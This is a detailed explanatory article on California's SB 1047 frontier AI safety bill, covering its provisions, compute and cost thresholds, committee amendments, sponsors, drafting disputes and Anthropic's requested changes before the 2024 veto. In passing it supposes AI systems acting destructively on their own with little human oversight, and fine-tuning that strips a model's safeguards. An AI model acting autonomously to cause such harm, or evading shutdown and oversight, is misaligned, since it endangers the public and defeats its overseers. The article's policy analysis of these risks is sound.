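# The campaign for California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and its 2024 veto

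## What SB 1047 would have required and how a California bill becomes law

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required the companies that train these models to write a safety plan, test each model before release, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or comparably serious damage. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

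State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill. Three organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

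### The route through the legislature

In California the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. A sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill, helps to write it and lobbies for it. (In Congress the word means the member who introduces the bill.)

A bill starts in its author's house, which for SB 1047 was the 40-member Senate. It goes first to one or more policy committees, which examine its substance and often ask for changes in return for their votes. Each committee's staff publish an analysis before the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for the 2 April hearing, described a bill that would also set up a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models.

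A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the appropriations committee, which can place it on the "suspense file", a list of costly bills that the committee takes up together at a later hearing. Many bills die there, and others are narrowed. KQED reported that in 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee limited AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by AI systems, to employment, and that its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then withdrew it. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly privacy committee that heard SB 1047 in June.

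After the full Senate passes a bill, it goes through the same stages in the 80-member Assembly. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. SB 1047 went through several rounds of amendments (CalMatters, 2024), so the Senate voted on it twice. Opponents and hesitant allies had many chances to ask for changes, and the sponsors had to keep majority support for each new version.

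The governor makes the final decision on most bills, and a veto was an ordinary risk for any bill that reached him. Newsom finished acting on the 2024 bills on 30 September, a month after the session ended. He vetoed nearly 16 percent of roughly 1,200, according to a second CalMatters (2024) report, on that year's new laws, compared with 15 percent in 2023 and under 8 percent in 2021.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. That takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, the number that the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) lists for a vetoed air pollution bill. SB 1047 had received more than 27 ayes in both of its Senate votes but had fallen six short of 54 in the Assembly.

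### Dates and votes

The dates and committee votes below come mainly from two bill-tracking services, in LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee hears it | |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file | 7–0 |
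| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee passes it with amendments | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee passes it with amendments | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurs in the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
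| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Published accounts disagree about the two August votes. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly count as 41 to 9. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80 seats, so this was probably the tally before the remaining members voted. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office the same day, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49 to 15, and many later accounts repeat that figure. The California State Assembly's official *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name.

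Both of the larger counts add up to 64, so one member may have switched from aye to no after the press release went out. The Assembly allows such switches, and Jacqui Irwin changed an aye to a no on another bill, SB 895, the same day. But the Journal notes no switch on SB 1047, and a miscount would explain the difference equally well. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Senate's concurrence vote as 29 to 9, one aye fewer than the official 30 to 9.

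None of these discrepancies changes the outcome. It matters more that the number of senators voting against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the August version required less of developers.

### Which models and developers the bill covered

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The number of operations is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and used computing power costing more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate this cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training.

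The bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. These thresholds coincide when one dollar buys 10^18 operations, and they diverge as the price of computing changes. If the price then halved, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and a developer could use twice as many before the bill applied. A limit on operations alone would have covered cheaper models every year, eventually including those of university laboratories and small companies. A limit on cost alone would have covered a developer that paid a high price for a modest amount of computing. Because the bill required both, it would not have covered a model trained for less than $100 million, however dangerous the model proved to be.

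From 2027, California's existing Government Operations Agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations by regulation, but not the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, stressed this limit in response to fears that regulators would gradually extend the bill to startups.

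The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is often done by someone other than the original developer. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The original developer also had duties concerning "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of its model. The definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy someone had fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake. The June version of the bill had no cost floor in that definition.

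The harm that developers had to guard against was "critical harm", and the bill set the bar high:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
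- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's model had not materially contributed to it.

### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to put protections in place against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training of the model and the operation of every copy under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's machines, which mattered for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The June committee analysis assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch.

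The bill centred on the safety and security protocol (SSP), the developer's own written plan for managing the risk of critical harm. The state would not have prescribed the tests, but the SSP would have had to set out protections and a testing procedure, explain how the tests dealt with later modification of the model, and list the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the SSP every year, and publish it with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could have requested the full version.

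Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model. The same rules would have applied to a model that a company kept for its own use, unless it used the model only for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

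Once a model was in use, a senior executive would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year. From 2026, the company would also have had to hire an independent auditor annually and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, a critical failure of its controls, or behaviour that no user had asked for, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

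SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. When a customer bought enough of it to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to cut off the resources. The rule would have applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about twelve days.

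The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Developers would have been barred from stopping employees from going to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of unreasonable risk would have been protected even for models below the bill's thresholds and even if the employer had broken no law. The protections also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers would have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

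### Enforcement and the public computing cluster

The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers for fines, damages and court orders. Fines for breaking the safety rules would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 percent. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

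The state could therefore act against a developer that had broken the rules but not yet hurt anyone, but only in narrow circumstances. A company that published a poor SSP, or none, faced no fine for that alone unless there was imminent danger. A judge could order it to comply, but Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin was explaining changes that the bill's own side had accepted.

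A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would give researchers and startups access to computing power. A 14-member consortium would have designed the cluster and reported by January 2026. The CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if a later state budget funded them.

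### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The bill's legal standard changed in August. The June text required the SSP to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to identify tests sufficient to give that assurance. The final text required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Calvin described it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

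The earlier "assurance" standard requires a developer to have good grounds for believing that its model is safe enough, while the later "care" standard requires it to act as a careful developer would. Suppose a company runs the best available tests and still can't tell whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. That uncertainty means it fails the assurance standard. Under the care standard, it can argue that it did everything a careful developer would have done. It might still lose, because a careful developer might have held the model back, but the attorney general would have to show that its conduct fell short.

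The difference was smaller than that example suggests, because "reasonable assurance" had never meant a guarantee. The final text also kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however careful the developer had been. Calvin presented the change as a clarification, arguing that models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

The final text also listed "relevant but not conclusive" factors for courts to consider in judging a developer's care: the quality of its SSP, how closely it had followed the plan, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company whose precautions fell behind its rivals' would have been easier to sue, but if every developer's plan was weak, a court would have had little to measure any one of them against.

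## How Senator Wiener and three sponsoring groups wrote and first revised the bill

Much of the bill that reached Newsom began as an outline that Wiener published in September 2023, a year before the veto. He was already talking to people about AI safety by March 2023, and he also attended what the New York Times called "A.I. salons", gatherings in San Francisco where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology's future. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten repeats the newspaper's account and adds that someone asked a former girlfriend of the blogger to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. The blogger took the rest of the story from anonymous supporters of the bill who wanted their side told, so it needs checking against the documents.

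### The outline bill, SB 294

The outline was SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do and contains no working legal text. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it too late in the year for it to go through the committees. His office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that lawmakers use such bills to collect comments before they write the full bill. Wiener planned to do this through the autumn and return with a full bill in January. The outline also served to attract sponsors.

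SB 294 already had most of the parts of SB 1047. Companies training the most advanced models would have to give the state plans covering the risks they were testing for, the warning signs they would act on, how they would respond, and when they would consider it dangerous to make a model more capable. A reviewing body would assess the plans and carry out audits. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. The outline also included CalCompute. The rules would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but Wiener had not yet chosen the figure. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) that the outline did not define a "frontier" model.

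Wiener's office named one organisation it had consulted, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the outline. He argued that if developers had clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities early and reacting to them, this would remove most of the risk and preserve almost all of the benefit. That idea became the safety and security protocol in SB 1047.

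SB 1047 did less on liability than the outline in SB 294, which had promised "strong liability" for companies that failed to take precautions. SB 1047 left injured people to sue under existing law and only required a new state office to propose jury instructions for such cases.

### What each sponsor brought

Of the three groups, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was the best known in AI research. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI researcher who also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. In 2023 CAIS had organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so CAIS set up the Action Fund as a separate body that could lobby more. Nathan Calvin did much of the public explaining of the bill on the fund's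 behalf.

Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say in AI policy. Sneha Revanur founded it and was its president, and Sunny Gandhi handled its political work. By the blogger's account, it had grown in four years to about a thousand young people across every inhabited continent. Revanur described its contribution to the bill only vaguely, as "youth input". Encode played a larger role later, when the sponsors were looking for allies.

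Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, cared less about catastrophes than about who would own and profit from AI. When the bill launched in February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, in which Olle discussed a market dominated by a handful of companies and what a public cloud could do for health care and disaster response.

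The sponsors' letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted at length in the committee's April analysis, show the same division. CAIS wrote about catastrophic risk and cited METR, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had concluded that the next generation of models needed careful checks because it was no longer obvious that they could not cause a catastrophe. Encode listed the safeguards and stressed how few companies they would affect. Economic Security wrote about prices, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models and could give favourable deals to firms they had a stake in.

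It seems more likely that Wiener's office, not Economic Security, put CalCompute in the bill, and the cluster probably gave Economic Security a reason to join. CalCompute was already in the September 2023 outline, and Wiener's office traced it to a Stanford University proposal for a national research cloud. Calvin has said that Wiener approached the sponsors only after the outline was out. Astral Codex Ten gives a different account, in which Economic Security thought of the cluster and "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with that of the safety groups. The dates don't fit that account well, though Economic Security may have suggested the cluster before the outline came out.

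Economic Security's own contribution was more likely a pricing rule that Wiener's office did not mention in its description of SB 294. The February text required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform price schedules and forbade them to discriminate between customers. Economic Security defended this rule in its letter, but the bill's authors dropped the rule in August after startups and large companies complained. CalCompute lasted longer and won praise even from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill.

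### Who wrote the text

Published accounts differ on whether Hendrycks drafted the bill or helped to craft it. The most detailed account from someone involved is Calvin's, from a May 2024 podcast episode about the bill, Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. He said that Wiener asked the three groups to help flesh out the intent bill. They supplied technical advice and suggested wording. Wiener and his legislative director were closely involved and made the final decisions on what went in.

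Opponents thought this understated the sponsors' role. In July 2024 Brandon Gorrell argued in the online magazine Pirate Wires that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". He cited Calvin's interview, a long thread in which Hendrycks explained the provisions shortly after Wiener introduced them, and Hendrycks's testimony to a legislative committee on 2 July. This evidence shows that Hendrycks knew the text well and campaigned for it, which nobody disputed. Gorrell cited no drafts or correspondence showing who wrote which parts. A second Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, made the same claim about Hendrycks personally. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who supported the bill, credited Wiener with writing it and nearly every faction of the AI world with revising it in *In Support of SB 1047*.

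Wiener had settled on the bill's structure before the Action Fund became a sponsor, and his office named only Christiano's group as a source for it. The technical definitions first appeared in SB 1047, after the sponsors had joined. CAIS was the only one of the three with its own AI researchers, so its staff probably wrote or shaped much of the technical language. Hendrycks very likely contributed, but how much of the wording was his own remains unknown. Sponsors in California help draft bills as part of their role.

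Calvin told Pirate Wires that CAIS created the Action Fund after Wiener had asked about co-sponsorship. The magazine settled on a slightly different order, in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to sponsor the bill. In both accounts, Wiener approached the advocates, rather than a lobbying group approaching him with a finished bill.

Gorrell's more serious charge was a conflict of interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and had operated in secret until the week the article appeared. By then the bill required outside audits, and Gorrell argued that Gray Swan stood to gain from the demand for them. Hendrycks replied that auditors would act like an accounting firm, checking whether a company had done what it claimed to have done without judging the quality of its tests. He added that Gray Swan had no plan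 to offer audits. Gorrell answered that it could still sell the testing tools the audits would depend on.

The bill's drafting history supports Hendrycks on the audits. The February version let developers decide whether to have outside audits. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked in the spring for audits to be mandatory, and an Assembly committee added that requirement in June. Gorrell had a point about testing, since the bill had required it from the start. Astral Codex Ten reports that Hendrycks gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after such attacks.

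Opponents also complained that Wiener had not consulted the people who build AI. Pirate Wires argued that Congress had met a wide range of experts and come away with calmer views, while Wiener had simply turned to Hendrycks and CAIS. Wiener's office said in September 2023 that it had consulted "a broad array of experts in industry and academia", and Calvin said in August 2024 that there had been months of engagement with industry, academics and open-source developers.

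Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different periods. Wiener published the outline almost five months before the bill and asked for comments, so AI companies could respond. But neither announcement named a large AI developer that had helped to shape the text, and the first version contained requirements that developers found baffling. From April onwards, industry objections changed the bill repeatedly. The complaint is therefore fairer to the drafting than to the bill on which the legislature finally voted.

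### The text of February 2024

The bill that Wiener introduced on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined the models it covered differently from the version that the legislature passed. ("Systems" became "Models" in March.) It set no minimum training cost. It covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if it could be expected to perform about as well as such a model on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A model of otherwise similar ability was still covered if it fell short on one benchmark.

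Wiener explained the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The largest models of the time had been trained with about 10^25 operations, and the average performance of models rises fairly predictably with the computing power used to train them. Tests had found warning signs in existing models but no hazardous capabilities. A model trained with ten times as much computing power would therefore be the first that nobody could assume was safe without testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure for its reporting requirements.

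The central idea was the "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable a harm, much like those listed in the final bill, that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what other people might do to the model later, such as retraining it or removing its safeguards.

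The duties followed in order:

1. Before training, the developer decided whether it could make the determination. It could do so if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe.
2. If it could, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury, and most of the other duties fell away.
3. If it could not, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and follow all "covered guidance". It could then train the model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
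4. After training, it tested the model and tried again to make the determination.
5. If it still could not, it needed safeguards against misuse before release, and had to hold the model back if the risk was still unreasonable. It also had to certify its compliance every year.

A careless determination did not protect a developer. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a risk that another developer of a similar model, or a body such as the federal AI Safety Institute, had already identified.

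The certificates went to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The Division would publish summaries of them, advise the attorney general on possible violations, accredit auditors, and charge fees to cover its costs. It would also advise on when an AI emergency might justify the governor in proclaiming a state of emergency. Its most important but less visible power was that it could, in effect, make rules without going through the formal process for regulations. Developers without a safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance", which included whatever guidance the Division issued, and the Division could also add criteria that every safety protocol had to meet.

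This part of the bill worried Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, who debated Calvin on the podcast. Ball accepted that governments should deal with AI, but wanted each existing agency to handle it within its own field. He argued that a central regulator would be used by industries that wanted to keep AI out of their markets. He also doubted that it would improve safety much, since the Chinese government would not care about qualifying for an exemption in California. Calvin argued that commercial pressure pushed companies to release models quickly, and that voluntary tests were too weak to counteract that pressure.

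Another weakness of covered guidance was that it included industry best practices and any standards "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". A developer could reasonably ask which experts, and a critic could point out that CAIS was itself a nonprofit with views on best practice. By early June, the bill no longer contained that wording.

### The first objections and the spring amendments

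Criticism began within two weeks. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), a commentary by a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that the bill undermined federal work and would hamper American innovation. The industry associations that wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, agreed about federal standards and also objected to the safety determination. They wrote that a developer had to make the determination before training a model but could make it only by testing the trained model. They argued that this "perpetual catch-22" would stop companies from training frontier models.

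The committee's staff answered that the Chamber had misread the bill. They said a developer did not have to make the determination before training, only decide whether it could. Staff expected that most developers could not, and that they would put the protections in place and train the model without it.

The staff were right about the bill's text, but the objection still revealed an oddity in its design. The bill offered developers an exemption from most of its duties when they knew least about their models, and attached a threat of perjury to mistaken claims. Only a company building a model weaker than an existing one could claim the exemption with much confidence.

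The spring amendments softened this mechanism without replacing it. The March text excused a developer that made a good-faith error if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. It also let companies offer cheap or free computing to universities and public bodies despite the pricing rule. Later in April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption", which described its effect more accurately. By June a developer claiming the exemption had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability, whereas the February text had required it to exclude the possibility.

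On 8 April the drafters also revised the definition of a covered model. They removed the phrase "in 2024" from the limit on operations, where it could be taken to mean that the limit applied only to models trained that year. They kept it in the clause on performance, which now covered any model trained with enough computing power to be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This made the clause even less clear, although the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee had already complained that nobody could tell which benchmarks counted or who would choose them, and Wiener had promised to clarify it.

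### Why the bill would have covered more models every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit of 10^26 would eventually miss models as capable as the ones that had prompted the bill. The performance clause covered those models, but it also extended the rule to ever smaller developers.

The cost of training a model is the number of operations multiplied by the price per operation. The cost of reaching the limit on operations fell only as computing became cheaper. The cost of meeting the performance clause fell for that reason and also as training methods improved. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of an operation halves every two years and that the number of operations needed for a given level of performance halves every year.

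| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2026 | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| 2028 | $25 million | about $1.6 million |

On these assumptions, a startup spending $1.6 million in 2028 would have had the same duties as Google. Wiener and the sponsors had not intended this. At the launch, Wiener's office had said that the bill applied to models costing more than $100 million, and Encode repeated the figure in its letter to the committee. The figure was a sound estimate of what 10^26 operations cost in 2024, but it was not in the bill. Critics who read the text correctly found that the rule would cover more models than the campaign said.

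Wiener announced a remedy before the Assembly's first hearing. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, adding that he wanted the bill to be "light touch", the AI newsletter Transformer reported in *Wiener*. The version of 5 June removed the performance clause and added the $100 million minimum to the operations threshold. Under the table's figures for 2028, a developer could use up to 4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

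The Senate's near-unanimous vote in May had therefore been for a version without the cost floor.

Some of the bill's supporters were unhappy with the changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through them clause by clause in a post titled *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The $100 million floor did weaken the bill's rationale, because Wiener had justified the threshold by what a model of that size might be able to do, and the floor was not tied to a model's abilities.

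In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that if models of 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous and their cost fell below $100 million, only the legislature could bring them back under the bill. The staff also saw the opposite possibility, that such models would prove harmless and regulators would waste time on them while models a thousand times larger went into use. The $100 million floor rested on the assumption that the second outcome was more likely. New dangers would then appear first in the most expensive models, which the bill would still cover, and cheap models would mostly do things that expensive ones had already shown to be safe or unsafe.

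### Shutdown and open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models worried that the bill would require them to switch off copies they no longer controlled, and that it would hold them responsible for what strangers did with those copies.

The worry about shutdown came from a vague definition. The February version of the bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping the model, and all its copies and derivatives, on every machine in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The drafters presumably meant the developer or cloud company that had to carry out the shutdown, but the text did not say so. A reader could conclude that the model needed a built-in way to be switched off anywhere. This reading led to the claim that the bill would end open-source AI.

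In the June text, the shutdown duty concerned the original developer and anyone operating a computing cluster. The text excluded models that people had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This meant that if anyone could download a model on standard terms, the duty did not extend to the downloaded copies. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a summary by a firm that tracks state legislation, took this exclusion as the answer to the open-source objection. The Chamber of Commerce called it unnecessarily hard to interpret, with some justification.

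On 18 June the Assembly committee simplified the definition of a full shutdown to mean halting the model's training, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee had also defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not cover a copy on somebody else's computer. The committee's staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown into its own hardware rather than into the model.

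### Fine-tuned models

The harder of the two problems was the developer's responsibility for other people's changes to its model. The February bill defined a derivative as any copy of an existing model, modified or not, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. The original developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not enable the production of a dangerous derivative, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The definition kept the developer responsible however much someone else retrained the model. A company that has published its model's parameters can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if it sold access through its own servers.

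Under the 5 June version, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing power used in its original training no longer counted as a derivative, and the original developer was no longer responsible for it. Developers had to tell fine-tuners how much computing power the original training had used so that fine-tuners could calculate the threshold.

Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the threshold of a quarter of the original training compute with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations. This changed little for the smallest covered models, since a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, but it helped the original developers of larger models a good deal. The developer of a model trained with 10^27 operations would have remained responsible for it until somebody used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to modify it, and the new rule transferred responsibility after about an eighth of that.

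The committee's staff doubted that either threshold was set at the right level. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of that training data. A malicious user could therefore change a model substantially while staying far below the threshold for fine-tuning, and the original developer would remain responsible. Staff wrote that it was unclear whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety under those conditions.

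The committee did not solve this problem, but it gave the Frontier Model Division the power to adjust both the training and fine-tuning thresholds from 2027, when there might be better evidence. Developers of open-weight models thus got a clear answer on shutdown but only a partial one on modification. If a few hours of cheap retraining could remove a model's safeguards, they still had to take that into account before release. The sponsors wanted this rule because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever removed its safeguards, but it was open-weight developers' main remaining reason to oppose the bill.

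Another side effect of the fixed amount was that a company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer with the full set of duties. The June text set no minimum cost for this. At the prices the sponsors were using, that much computing power cost about $30 million, and the cost would fall every year. The committee assured readers that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million. This was true of the original models, but a smaller company could have come under the bill for much less by fine-tuning one. The final text later addressed this with a $10 million floor.

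### Where the Assembly committee made the bill stricter

Most accounts of the June changes describe concessions. The Assembly committee also tightened the bill, sometimes in response to the same objections.

The committee considered the Chamber of Commerce's argument that the exemption was unusable because developers would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. Senate staff had rejected this argument in April, but the committee agreed that the requirement was confusing and abolished the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol and assess the risks, and could no longer opt out by certifying that the model was harmless.

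The committee found several gaps that favoured developers. The bill exempted derivatives from most of its requirements but didn't say that someone else had to own them, so a company could have copied its own model onto other machines and claimed the copy was exempt. The definition of a developer excluded "a computing cluster", which might have let OpenAI avoid the bill's requirements by buying one. The bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The staff checked a dictionary and worried that this word only obliged developers to try, so the committee replaced it with a plain prohibition.

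The committee also widened the range of harms the bill covered. In the February version, a cyberattack or a crime by an autonomous model counted only if it did $500 million of damage. The Future of Life Institute had objected that this figure was remarkably high and hard to assess in a test. The committee kept it but added mass casualties as an alternative, so an attack that killed many people but destroyed little property would also count. It also narrowed the exception for harms that people could easily have caused without the model, limiting it to information that was already publicly accessible. Staff gave the example of a robot that went on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have applied under the old wording, because a person could easily have done the same with a knife.

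The committee required audits by accredited outside auditors starting in 2028. Because the Frontier Model Division would now both accredit the auditors and adjust the thresholds, the committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a five-member board with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. The August amendments removed the Division from the bill.

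Wiener accepted all of this and promised to work further with the committees on enforcement and whistleblowers. Enforcement was the larger remaining issue. The bill allowed a court to halt or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it did not limit fines in the same way. The attorney general could still seek 10 percent of a model's development cost from a company that broke the rules without harming anyone.

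## The amendments negotiated with Anthropic

Anthropic's main objection to the July text of the bill was the attorney general's power to fine a company that had harmed nobody. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude, expected to fall under the bill and already had a written safety plan much like the one the bill would have required. On 23 July 2024 Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, asking for changes. Three weeks later the committee passed a version that included many of them.

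In the letter, Anthropic (2024) took a formal position used in California lobbying, "support if amended", which means that the writer will support a bill if the legislature makes stated changes. Anthropic promised its support only if the legislature made every change on its list, and left open whether it would support a bill with only some of them. It would not support the July text.

### What Anthropic wanted to keep

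Dempsey wrote that AI systems would probably soon be able to cause catastrophes, either because people misused them for cyberattacks and biological weapons or because the systems acted destructively on their own. He also thought private companies had too little incentive to manage these risks without regulation.

He wanted to keep what he called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers of the most powerful models should have a plan like the safety and security protocol (SSP), be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic's own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was to test each new generation of models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar plans, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May to publish one. Anthropic had used its policy for two product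 launches and considered the burden reasonable for any company that could spend $100 million on training a model.

Dempsey wanted to remove or change most of the rest of the bill: the broad power to punish developers before any harm occurred, the new state office, and rules on pricing, labour and cloud customers that he thought did little to prevent catastrophes. He blamed these provisions for much of the opposition to the bill and predicted that cutting them could broaden its support.

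### The case for liability after a catastrophe

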